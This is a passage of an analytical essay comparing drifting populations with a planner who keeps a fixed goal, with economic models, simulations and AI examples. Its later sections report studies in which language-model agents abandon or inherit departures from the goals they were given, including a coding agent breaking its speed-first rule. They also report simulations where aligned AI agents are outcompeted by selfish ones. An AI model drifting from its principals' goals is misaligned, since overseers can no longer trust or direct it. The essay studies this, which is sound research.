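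These theorems require markets in which people can bet on every event. Real markets are incomplete, and Blume and Easley show that the result can then fail, for example because a mistaken belief leads somebody to save more. Nobody in the delta could have insured against a fungus that nobody had heard of. The theorems support trusting markets to reward foresight about familiar, repeated and tradable risks, but have little bearing on other risks.

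### Too few cultures to choose from

Firms and wheel designs succeed or fail fairly quickly, but the economist Robin Hanson argues that norms shared by whole societies no longer do. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and many related essays, he accepts that cultural evolution made humans successful and still works well for things like technology and business methods, where firms try many alternatives and the bad ones fail. But people enforce norms about family, work, status or war on one another, so a single household cannot easily try out its own.

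A few centuries ago, the world had many thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. Their surroundings changed slowly, and famine, disease and war destroyed some of them. Since then, Hanson argues, trade, schooling and mass media have merged them into a few large cultures whose elites increasingly share one set of values. Wealth and peace let societies with harmful norms survive, conditions change faster, and activists change norms faster. With so little variety and such weak selection, he expects most of these changes to be harmful, as most random changes to a working machine would be. His main example is falling birth rates.

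The standard biological model of a population following a moving target shows how these conditions combine. Suppose that a norm is a number, and that a culture whose norm is a distance d from the best one grows more slowly by (s/2)d², where s is the strength of selection. If V is the variance of norms among cultures, selection moves the average norm towards the best by about sVd per generation. When the best norm itself moves by k per generation, the average falls behind until the two speeds match, at

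d = k ÷ (sV).

The growth lost to this lag is k²/(2sV²). If variety and selection both halve while change becomes twice as fast, the average norm lags eight times as far behind and the loss is 32 times as large. With no variety, the average never catches up. (The model ignores the loss from variety itself, since cultures on either side of the average do worse or better than it.)

Random changes in norms can be useful across many cultures but not in a single one. If a culture's norm moves one unit up or down at random each generation, it will typically end up about ten units from where it began after a hundred generations. Among 400 cultures that do this independently, the average moves only about half a unit, and selection can act on the differences between them. A single world culture has no such differences, so the same changes are just errors. A population therefore benefits from drift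 only if it has many separate lineages and those with harmful norms fail soon enough for selection to act.

One reply to Hanson is that societies can learn from each other without anybody dying. Governments copy foreign schools and tax systems, and migrants move to places where life is better. This kind of selection may be faster today than ever. But it works best for practices with visible results and less well for norms whose harm appears only after two generations. Copying also reduces the variety it depends on. In an experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), partly separated groups kept more varied solutions and developed more complex ones than groups in which everybody could learn from everybody.

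Selection among societies also probably never worked as well as Hanson's contrast requires. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out or broke up, and estimated that a single norm that benefits a group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through selection among groups. At that speed, selection could have kept norms suited to conditions only if those conditions hardly changed. Conditions now change within decades, so the weakness of past selection does not make the present safer.

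Others object to measuring the success of norms by growth, since people who have one child and a life they enjoy may be getting exactly what they want. Hanson replies that their values will then dwindle, while insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish, come to dominate. That forecast assumes that children raised in these groups will keep staying and that the groups' birth rates will remain high. But it is a fair warning to anyone who wants today's values to last, because values can disappear even when they suit the people who hold them.

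People, unlike rice, can notice that they are adapting badly, and this is the best reason for hope. Demographers saw birth rates falling long ago, and governments have responded with child benefits, parental leave and cheaper nurseries, but these have usually raised births only modestly. To do better, people would have to know which norms are responsible, agree to change them, and find a way to do so. That would again require a planner, who would have only a few societies to learn from.

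## Whether a fixed-goal agent can run the varied trials itself

The manager who sows at random is the strongest reply to the case for drifting populations. She admits that her foresight is often bad, and she runs trials she expects to fail.

For the reply to hold, the agent needs variants she would not have chosen on her own judgement, the resources to run them, and a sound way to judge the results. She must also be able to stop a trial that goes wrong, revive one she ended too early, and survive if they all fail.

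### When long shots are worth taking

Suppose a trial costs 5, and finding a method that works is worth 1,000. One good method is enough, so a second success adds nothing. If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then running n trials at once brings an expected net gain of

1,000 × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) − 5n.

If p is 1 per cent, the first trial adds 10 in expected value, and each trial costs 5. Each further trial adds a little less, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. The 69th adds 5.05 and the 70th adds 4.998, so the best number is 69, with an expected gain of about 155 after costs. There is still about a 50 per cent chance that all 69 fail.

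A manager who puts the chance of success at 0.1 per cent expects the first trial to cost 5 and return 1, so she runs none. If the true chance is 1 per cent, she misses an expected gain of 155 from running 69 trials. If she is right, running those trials anyway would lose about 278 on average.

Indiscriminate exploration therefore protects against bad judgement, but it uses a lot of resources. The 69 trials are worth running only if the true chance is above 0.61 per cent. Someone who cannot tell which of the two figures is right should prefer 69 trials to none only if she thinks the higher figure is at least 64 per cent likely to be right.

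Doubt about her own pessimism justifies some trials, but far fewer than 69. If she thinks the two figures equally likely, the best number to run at once is 11, for an expected gain of about 3. If she runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, she can also learn from the failures. She should then give up after 25 failures, when the lower figure has become too likely to justify another trial, and her expected gain is about 6.

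The size of the prize matters as much as the odds. If success were worth 10,000, even the pessimistic manager would run 693 trials. So ignoring a planner's judgement works best when trials cost little compared with the prize and planners tend to underrate unfamiliar options. It wastes resources when those options really are as unlikely to succeed as they seem.

Poor foresight can even call for more trials than good foresight does. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated throwing darts at boards of 100 squares, most with small payoffs and a few with enormous ones. If each throw cost $4,000, somebody with perfect aim would throw 29 times on average, hitting only the squares worth more than $4,000. Somebody throwing at random did best with at least 100 throws.

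### Trying what she would not have chosen

Computer scientists call the underlying choice the *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines with unknown odds. Each round, a player can use the machine that has paid best so far (exploitation) or learn about another (exploration). March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, discusses the same trade-off in firms. Returns from exploration come later and are less certain than returns from exploitation, so organisations that learn from results tend to cut exploration back, just as the manager will be tempted to save money by cutting the trial plots.

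Bandit algorithms keep exploring by choosing partly at random. The simplest ones pick any option at random in a small, fixed share of rounds. *Thompson sampling* picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

Suppose the manager's usual crop succeeds in 40 per cent of years. She knows nothing about a new crop, so she treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which makes her estimate 50 per cent. She tries it and it fails. By Laplace's rule, her estimate drops to a third, below the old crop's rate. If she always sows the crop that looks best, she will never try the new one again. If the new crop in fact succeeds in 80 per cent of years, she has a one in five chance of making this mistake in the first year. Under Thompson sampling, she would still sow it in the second year with a probability of 36 per cent. That probability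 would fall to 22 per cent after another failure, but it would never reach zero.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and then avoided cold ones too. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that a learner who overrates an option keeps trying it and discovers the mistake, but if she underrates it, she avoids it and never does. Denrell also extends the theory to learners who use the option less often instead of avoiding it entirely.

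This happens to the households too. Denrell and March show that competition and reproduction are biased in the same way against risky and novel alternatives. If a family sows the new crop in the crop's one bad year, it loses its seed, and nobody is left to sow the crop in the good years. The bias weakens when adaptation is slow, imprecise or forgetful, but people then also keep using bad methods for longer. The households get some of this imprecision by accident when they mix up their sacks, and the manager can get it by drawing lots.

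A planner can spread good practice too efficiently. For his best-known result, March simulated an organisation of 50 people with beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts that none of them could observe. The organisation also had an official code of beliefs. People gradually adopted the code, and the code was updated to match the majority view among people whose beliefs were more accurate than it was. In the end everybody agreed, rightly or wrongly. These shared beliefs were most accurate when the code had changed quickly and people had adopted it slowly. Once everyone believes the code, nobody holds a different belief that could correct it. A manager who orders all her foremen to copy the best field at once has the same problem.

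Later work suggests that she needs patience more than constant experiments. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's simulation, finds that free experimentation helps a great deal but that an organisation can have too much of it. *Cautious Exploitation* finds that organisations adapt well in many settings if they mostly use what seems best but are slow to change their minds about what that is. A manager following this approach would give the new crop several years before dropping it.

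Random choice can't make the manager's trials independent of one another. Scherer warns that one organisation's trials tend to resemble each other when it favours certain technical approaches, and even mild resemblance is enough to turn the expected gain in the example above into a loss. If her 70 trials are really 35 ideas, each tried twice under different names, her chance of a success drops from about 50 to 30 per cent, and the expected gain of 155 becomes a loss of 53. The households may also copy one another, but no single person's taste limits what they try.

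### Judging the results

The figures so far depend on the manager being able to tell which methods work. Suppose instead that her test passes every method that works and also 1 in 100 of those that don't. Since only 1 in 100 methods works, about half of those that pass don't work. If she adopts one of the passing methods at random, her expected gain from 69 trials falls from 155 to 32. If the test passes 1 in 20 of the failures, she can expect to lose 179. The test has to be more accurate when successes are rarer, and they are rare in trials that a planner expects to fail.

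More trials do not make up for a bad evaluator, just as they did not correct the wrong target in Lo and Zhao's model. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats choosing AI models by their test scores as a form of selection. In most simulated cases, the surviving models scored highly but had little of the value that the tests were meant to detect. The only arrangement that significantly improved all three tracked measures combined increasingly capable evaluators with tests that changed over time.

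The households judge their trials by the harvest, which reliably shows whether a crop survived but measures only growth. A manager who wants people fed could use the same harvest as a first test and then count who eats it. Her evaluation would be at least as good as the households', provided she waits as long as they do for the results.

### All at once or one after another

At RAND, the economist Richard Nelson studied varied trials under one goal. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended parallel projects most clearly when the advance sought is large, when nobody knows which design is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

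Scherer retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, while any other design needs another $100 million and 50 months. The air force picks a good design if any prototype produces one. Nelson valued each month of delay at $1 million.

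| Prototypes | Expected cost | Expected months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $90.0m | 58.0 | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 | $146.1m |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, and three are best once the cost of delay is included. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the last row of the table. If the air force builds one prototype, looks at it, and builds another only if the first is disappointing, it spends less than under any parallel plan but waits longest. Whether this is better than building in parallel depends on how much the delay costs.

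Running some trials at the same time and others in sequence usually does well. In one of Scherer's examples, each experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of a success worth $25,000 a year. If a firm must run all its experiments in the first year, it should run 108, which gives it a 66 per cent chance of success. If it can spread them over two years and stop early, it should plan for up to 174, which raises the chance to 83 per cent and makes its profits substantially higher. Allowing a third or fourth year adds little more.

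If the manager runs her trials one at a time and stops at the first success, she expects to need only 50 of the 69, which raises her net gain from 155 to 250. The households cannot stop early, so families with failing methods carry on until they lose their land, even after a neighbour has found a method that works.

Stopping can be a mistake, so she should also keep the means to resume. In December 1941, according to Scherer, the leaders of the American atomic bomb project considered centrifuges one of the two best ways of separating uranium. Centrifuges proved intractable, and the project cancelled the plant in November 1942. Decades later they were the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted a bomb. The idea survived because people had written it down, whereas a strain of rice that the households abandon survives only if somebody happens to keep the seed.

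Some trials cannot be stopped. A new crop, for example, may escape into the canals as a weed. If each trial has a one in a thousand chance of doing damage worth 5,000, the expected damage raises its cost from 5 to 10, and with a 1 per cent chance of success even the first trial is not worth running. The households would run it anyway, because nobody counts the damage to the neighbours.

The manager also needs a large enough stock to absorb failed trials. If she wants the highest growth rate rather than the highest average, she needs a stock of about 400 before even one trial with a 1 per cent chance of success is better than none, and about 730 before 69 such trials are. Below 400, the likely small loss outweighs the unlikely large gain, as it did for Kelly's gambler.

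A population can run trials that none of its members should choose, because the families who fail bear the loss. A family with a stock of 10 would be foolish to spend half of it on a 1 per cent chance of finding a method worth 1,000. But if 69 families in the delta do so by mistake, there is an even chance that at least one of them will find it. A planner as large as the population can absorb the losses from the same trials, but a small one must avoid them.

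### Ten thousand agents and one problem

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search met nearly all of these conditions, and the company had deliberately made it varied.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate. It asked some groups to prove that fluid motion stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, although either proof would be enough. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used another AI system, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

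OpenAI also reassigned agents as results came in. It had started on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, and on some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved one of the easier problems, which concerned fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then took agents off the other prize problems, gave them this result and set them to work on Navier–Stokes. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once.

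The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) on Navier–Stokes alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public prices of an earlier model. OpenAI could afford to lose that much. A failed proof does no damage, and a computer can check a successful one.

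So a fixed-goal agent can run varied trials at very large scale, at least where failure is harmless and the evaluator is nearly perfect. But the search was far from blind, because the agents had learned from existing mathematics and OpenAI pointed them towards the most promising problem. They all ran on successive versions of one model, so any blind spot in it may have affected every group. OpenAI did not compare the search with one in which every agent tried the same approach, so nobody knows how much the variety contributed.

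OpenAI launched the effort after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later connected it with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. (A dispute over credit followed.) Even so, the rumour had the same effect as raising p from 0.1 to 1 per cent. OpenAI already had a new model that was doing unusually well at mathematics, but it took other people's independent work to suggest that the long shot was worth paying for.

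### What it costs to keep successors loyal

OpenAI's agents worked for four days, watched by the people who wanted the proof. But a manager who wants to feed the delta for centuries has to hand the trials to others, who will hand them on again, and the goal could change at each handover.

Some writers on the far future of AI conclude that competition favours less than perfect goal stability. An agent that wants its successors to be powerful, whatever their goals, can create them quickly and try bold new designs, while an agent that insists on its own goal must first verify that each design preserves it. But agents whose successors resemble them leave more descendants of their own kind. If both pressures operate, the most successful level of stability lies somewhere between none and perfect.

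Suppose one in five successors would adopt a different goal if nobody checked them, and each halving of this share lowers the growth rate by 0.007 per generation because checking takes time and staff. The number of successors who still hold the original goal then grows fastest when checking reduces the share to about 1 in 100. Halving it again to 1 in 200 would lower growth by another 0.007, but the additional successors who kept the goal would raise it by only 0.005.

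At the best level of checking, the manager loses 0.040 per generation, three quarters of it to the checking itself. With no checks, she would lose 0.223. She should therefore check a great deal but stop short of perfection. A rival that doesn't care what its successors want avoids both losses, so even at the best level of checking, her holdings halve relative to the rival's about every 17 generations.

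The calculation assumes that she has many successors and that those who stray merely stop helping. She should check more if she has a single heir in each generation, because a 1 per cent risk of straying at each handover leaves a 37 per cent chance that the goal survives a hundred handovers. She should also check more if successors who stray would fight her for the land.

A related conjecture is that the best level of stability is lower in new territory, whether that is empty land or a new class of ideas. Whoever reaches unclaimed resources first gets them, so an agent loses more growth by spending time on checking. Successors built for an unfamiliar kind of territory are also harder to verify. If each halving of the share of strays reduces growth by four times as much as before, the best share rises from 1 in 100 to about 4 in 100, and the total loss rises to 0.105 per generation. But in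 a settled delta, a careful manager loses little by being slow.

This is reasonable but untested. New territory may also make a successor that strays from the goal more dangerous, because it can seize the territory and keep it. People who think that competition disfavours stability point out that the most powerful countries are not those that police their citizens' beliefs most strictly, but these countries differ in many other ways too. Software may also need less checking. A program can copy itself exactly, so checking one copy covers all of them, and more checking is needed only when the program builds something different from itself.

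That burden seems hard to avoid for long if others keep improving. In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, unrewarded helpfulness erodes faster when more AI generations fit into one human generation. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates an economy of AI agents that follow written principles, which can drift. Agents that were simply altruistic soon lost out to selfish mutants that gave humans less. Refusing to trade with selfish partners helped for a while, but alignment eventually collapsed in these populations too. Nobody checks the agents' goals in either model, so the models show the selection pressure that the manager's checks would have to resist, but not whether those checks would succeed.

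### Whether AI agents keep their goals

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents keep to a goal they are given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models run a simulated investment fund. They gave the models a goal, such as maximising profit, then sent them news and emails urging them to cut carbon emissions instead. On a drift scale from 0 to 1, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when plainly told to maximise profit. A more emphatic instruction greatly reduced drift, and the best model then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

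In another version, the models had to pursue the opposite goal for a time to achieve their own. The longer they did so, the worse they were at switching back. The patient planner who plans to raise cattle until she has won and feed people afterwards may have the same difficulty.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Under the original pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed practically no drift. But when newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal, many continued in the wrong direction. After a long period off course, several models recognised their proper goal and put new money into the right shares, but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. When a task is delegated, a successor that would otherwise keep to its goal may therefore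 still go wrong by treating its predecessor's record as a guide.

The newest results come from long tasks without such pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build 3D computer games from scratch, which took hours and around a thousand model calls. An AI reviewer judged that between 96 and 100 per cent of the steps sampled from three systems still served the task, and the agents did not get worse towards the end.

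The agents did change their plans. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its original plan fell from 100 to 91 per cent in the last quarter of the work, while all of its sampled steps still served the goal. It could therefore change its methods while keeping its goal fixed, over several hours at least. Nobody tried to persuade these agents to abandon their task, so the result is compatible with the weaknesses that Menon and colleagues found.

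Agents that learn from experience after release may be less steady. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that alignment tends to decay in agents that refine their own strategies in use, and that existing training methods offer limited protection.

What counts as drift is not always clear either. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule that put speed ahead of security, and planted comments in the code in favour of security. By the ninth of twelve tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run. It hardly ever did so when the rule put security first and the comments favoured speed. The agent abandoned its instructions, but one could equally say that it kept a deeper preference for security that it had acquired in training.

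*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives. The manager would have the same trouble with a tenant who replaced his barley with cattle. She couldn't tell from seeing the cattle whether he had found a better way to feed people or had come to like owning cattle.

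## What changing goals adds beyond changing strategies

The manager can imitate the households' changing strategies by sowing at random, but she cannot let her goal drift as theirs do. There are three serious suggestions for what changing goals might add. A different goal may be easier to learn from, it may change how rivals behave, or it may be a better goal.

### Goals that are easier to learn from

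An animal that makes a fatal mistake can't learn from it. In 1991 Ackley and Littman simulated one way round this problem, in which agents inherit goals as well as behaviour. Their agents lived on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks, one that chose its movements and changed as it learned, and another that rated how good its situation was and stayed fixed for life. Agents learned to repeat moves that raised the rating and avoid moves that lowered it. Offspring inherited both networks with random changes, and nobody specified that food was good or carnivores bad. An agent born with a high rating for carnivores would have learned to approach them.

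Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both inheritance and learning outlived the others, but they gave no statistical tests and few of the settings needed to repeat the work. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, running each version 4,000 times and stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps.

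| What the agents did | Average time before the population died out |
|---|---|
| Inherited and learned | 1,075 steps |
| Learned, without inheriting | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 |
| Moved at random | 864 |
| Inherited, without learning | 837 |

Inheritance added about 6 per cent to what learning alone achieved. Some of this gain may have come from inherited behaviour, because no version passed on only the goals. The design of the learner mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of if–then rules, agents that only learned lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural agents that both learned and inherited.

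Inherited goals can also deteriorate when bad ones do too little harm for selection to remove them. In runs of more than three million steps, Ackley and Littman found that once agents were born with good behaviour, selection no longer removed faults in the part that guided their learning. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) similarly reports that, in another simulation, inherited rewards for unimportant foods were less stable than those for normal food, and a large food supply stopped evolution altogether.

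Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated a learner's goal from the standard by which they judged the learner. Their simulated animal lived on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It scored a point for every step on which it was not hungry, and a meal kept hunger away for one step. Drinking scored nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a 10 per cent chance at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 *reward functions*, the rules that set how much reward a learning program gets in each state, and let the animals learn for 75,000 steps.

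The best reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, 0.5 for being neither, and 1 for being thirsty but not hungry. Many functions did better than any that rewarded eating alone, and all of these made thirst unpleasant to a hungry animal. The best function's penalty for thirst in a hungry animal was only 0.04. Animals that valued drinking too highly stayed well watered but ate less. A small dislike of thirst presumably helps because the animal learns immediately that drinking is worthwhile, without having to trace a later meal back to it.

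Such helpful goals matter most to learners with limited abilities. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that hunted worms and gave it an extra reward for doing things it had not done recently. In one test, the bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. A bird rewarded only for eating took about 116,000 steps per worm, while one that moved at random took 167. With most of the reward attached to novelty, the bird took 13. A bird that kept track of where it had already looked took 9 without any extra reward. In another test, the bird could see the worms, and the extra reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach food from anywhere.

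Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a goal different from its designer's. Evolution has limits too. Robson and Samuelson (2011) point out in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that times have changed too quickly for people to have evolved a taste for drive-through breakfasts, but they have evolved to enjoy the relief of hunger.

### Rewards that change with the world

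The birds and the thirsty animals kept the same reward function for life. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, let rewards change between generations while the world changed. He simulated a population of animals that ate plants, reproduced, and lived for up to 200 simulated seconds. At first they earned a reward of 0.3 for each unit of food, 1 for each offspring and 0.3 for each coin they picked up. Coins were useless, and collecting them took time and energy. Bailey then gradually raised the supply of coins from 10 to over 100 every ten seconds, running the simulation for up to 20,000 seconds.

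In some runs, mothers passed on altered rewards. If a mother had earned more from coins than her inherited expectation for her age, her young received a slightly higher reward for coins, and if she had earned less, a slightly lower one. The table shows how many populations survived.

| What could change | Coins increased slowly | Coins increased quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
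| Bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour, by learning | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and bodies | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Behaviour and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Behaviour, rewards and bodies | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Where populations survived, the reward for a coin had fallen from 0.3 to about 0.03 or 0.04. The rule that changed this reward did not depend on whether coins were useful, so a mother who happened to find many coins passed on a greater liking for them. Selection corrected for this because animals that spent their time on coins had fewer young, and fewer young then inherited the higher reward. This comes close to blind variation in goals, except that all four hundred animals shared one learned policy, which followed what most of them were rewarded for more than each animal's own rewards.

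The same rule worked in the other direction. When Bailey made the coins nourishing, the reward for them rose to its maximum of 1, and all twelve populations survived. All twelve died out before their rewards could adjust when he made the coins strongly poisonous and quickly increased their number.

The other populations died out mainly because they did not learn in time to collect fewer coins, rather than because their rewards were fixed. Those rewards included a penalty for dying early, and Bailey notes that animals could have earned more under the original rewards by collecting fewer coins and living longer. A planner who foresaw the danger of collecting so many coins could have cut back without caring about them any less. The change of goals made up for poor foresight, much as the love of novelty did for the bird.

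A designer whose goal never changes can also get this benefit. Singh and colleagues chose the reward function that maximised a fixed score, and in *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues treat choosing what an agent should want as an ordinary design problem for someone with an objective. The manager could pay her tenants a bonus for keeping the canals clear, although she cares only about food. She could even adjust the bonuses by Bailey's rule and close the estates with bad results.

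But the manager's tools would then have goals of their own. Tenants who have come to love cattle may refuse to give up their herds, as simulated animals cannot refuse to hand over their worms, so she has to put effort into checking on them. She also needs room to make mistakes. Singh and colleagues could run thousands of lifetimes before choosing a reward, whereas each of Bailey's populations had only one history. If the manager has a single estate and the wrong bonus ruins it, she cannot try another bonus.

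### When rivals can see what someone wants

A goal can also benefit the person who holds it because of how other people respond to it. Economists have studied this using models in which preferences, instead of actions, pass from one generation to the next. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) surveys the results.

One of her examples fits two families who fish the same lagoon. If one family puts in effort x and the other puts in y, the first earns

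(10 − y/2)x − x².

Extra effort catches more fish but becomes steadily more tiring, and the neighbours' effort leaves fewer fish to catch. A family that cares only about its own earnings does best with an effort of x = 5 − y/4, where y is the neighbours' effort. Two such families each settle at an effort of 4 and earn 16.

Suppose one family becomes spiteful and wants to maximise its own earnings minus half of its neighbours'. Its best effort is now 5 − y/8, where y is the neighbours' effort, so it cuts back only half as much as before when they fish harder. It fishes at 4.52. The neighbours know its new goal, expect the lagoon to be crowded, and cut their own effort to 3.87.

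| Who is fishing | Earnings of each family |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary families | 16.00 and 16.00 |
| A spiteful family and an ordinary one | 16.02 and 14.98 |
| Two spiteful families | 14.81 and 14.81 |

The spiteful family earns slightly more than it would if it tried only to earn as much as possible. In a large population that meets in random pairs, spite this strong therefore spreads while it is rare. It stops at about 13 per cent of families, because spiteful families increasingly meet each other. By then average earnings have fallen from 16 to 15.87. A milder spite, which subtracts only a fifth of the neighbours' earnings, can take over the population and keep out both stronger and weaker versions. Every family then earns about 15.6, compared with the original average of 16.

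Where people work better together, kindness spreads instead. If each unit of the neighbours' effort raised the return on a family's own effort by a half instead of lowering it, families would come to value their neighbours' earnings a third as much as their own. Each would earn 46.9, compared with 44.4 if all cared only about themselves.

Both results depend on people knowing what others want. Alger shows that when preferences are hidden, the families who maximise their own earnings do best. Someone with a secret grudge still overfishes, but others don't fish less in response because they don't know about the grudge.

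The manager can get the same advantage without the grudge. Biologists have modelled animals that inherit a rule for responding to a partner's effort, and Alger points out that these rules lead to the same equations as inherited preferences do. So the manager could announce that she will fish at 5 − y/8 and keep to it, while still caring only about feeding people. But once the neighbours have cut back to 3.87, she would earn more by reducing her own effort to 4.03, and if they expect her to do that, they will not cut back so far. She therefore needs something that holds her to the rule and that the neighbours can check, such as a deposit she forfeits if she breaks the rule.

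A binding promise can do better than this particular grudge. If she commits to an effort of 4.29, the neighbours do best with 3.93, and she earns 16.07. She could also hire a foreman who is known to hate the neighbours and let him decide.

The households keep some advantage where people can judge each other's characters but cannot enforce contracts. A bad temper also covers situations that no agreement anticipated, which is useful under deep uncertainty. But the family brings the same temper to work that depends on cooperation, and it drives away help. The manager, by contrast, can be hard about fishing and generous about repairing the dykes.

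### Finding a goal by acting without one

In his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness", James March made a direct case for letting goals change. He objected to the idea that people should know what they want before they act. Adults keep developing new wants, he argued, and people who demand a reason before doing anything will seldom discover them. He recommended playfulness, which meant temporarily allowing oneself to act without good reasons, and suggested treating goals as hypotheses to test.

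Suppose the manager's daughter joins a drumming group because a friend has joined. She has no interest in music at first, but within a year she cares about it more than anything else. Planning for her earlier goals would not have led her to music, and she is glad she joined.

Whether she gained by taking up drumming depends on the standard used to judge the change. If she had always wanted an absorbing life but didn't know what would absorb her, drumming was a strategy she discovered by experiment, and an agent with a fixed goal can experiment too. If she had no such wish, the change is a gain by her new goal but not by her old ones. Her being glad proves little, because a drug that made her love counting gravel would have left her just as glad.

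People seem to be bad at predicting what will satisfy them, which supports March's advice. Robson and Samuelson begin with a finding that people expect to be much happier in California, although people who live there are no happier than anyone else. Their explanation also weakens the case for trusting later satisfaction. They assume that feelings are limited in strength and that people make mistakes when two options feel nearly alike. Evolution can reduce these mistakes by making feelings most sensitive around the outcomes a person is likely to face next, which requires feelings to readjust after each big change in her life. People choose better if they do not expect the readjustment. The daughter's contentment a year later may therefore reflect this readjustment as well as the merits of drumming.

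A person also can't learn all her standards from experience. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can make an animal better adapted only if the animal has an innate way to evaluate its actions, such as feeling pain when injured. If the daughter learned to value music because it satisfied another standard, and learned that standard because it satisfied a third, the chain has to end in a standard she did not learn.

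This does not fully answer March. People usually revise their goals a little at a time, judging each change by the goals they are keeping for the moment. Each change may look like an improvement both before and after they make it, even if they would have hated the final result at the start. This can happen without anyone being foolish or mistaken at any point. But no single standard applies to the whole series of changes, so calling it progress means judging it by the final goals. In a drifting population, even the innate standards change, and they need only be compatible with survival.

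### Resources kept and goals lost

The same history can therefore be a success or a failure. Suppose the manager and the households begin with equal holdings, and the figures from the earlier calculation about checking successors apply. The manager's loyal successors fall behind by 0.040 per generation on the logarithmic scale. The households check nothing and lose no growth, but each generation a fifth of those who still want to feed the delta come to want something else.

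| Generations | Manager's loyal holdings, compared with all the households' | Part of the households' holdings still meant to feed the delta |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 11% |
| 25 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 14% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1.8% | practically none |

The households lead in share of resources from the first generation, and their lead keeps growing. If the strategy-stealing assumption held exactly, the manager would keep up with them. She is ahead throughout when judged by the original goal. She devotes six times as much to feeding people as the households do after ten generations, and thousands of times as much after fifty.

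The second comparison counts only resources that people mean to use for food. Cattle land may also feed people in the delta without anybody intending it. Suppose an acre owned by families who have changed their goals feeds a tenth as many local people as an acre of the manager's land. Because the families' holdings grow faster, they feed more local people than she does after about 58 generations. They would then be ahead by her standard as well as their own. If they sell all the beef abroad, they never catch up by her standard, however much land they own.

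Among Bailey's animals, a stronger liking for coins did not always lead to collecting more of them. The populations that kept their full liking for coins collected almost every coin until they died out. Most of the populations whose liking faded were still picking up a few coins thousands of seconds later. Someone who wanted coins would therefore do better with the first kind over a short period and with the second over a long one. In the slow runs where bodies could evolve too, the animals became small and short-lived, and their numbers grew enormously. They ended up collecting coins as fast as new ones arrived, though each coin gave them only about a tenth of the original reward.

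The coins were collected by luck, since selection favoured large populations and these happened to pick up a lot of them. Hanson worries that cultural drift will not happen to preserve the things people value now. The manager also has to decide by what she values now. She does not value owning land in itself, so before she lets her successors choose their own goals, she needs to estimate how much food they would leave in the delta once they had stopped caring about it.
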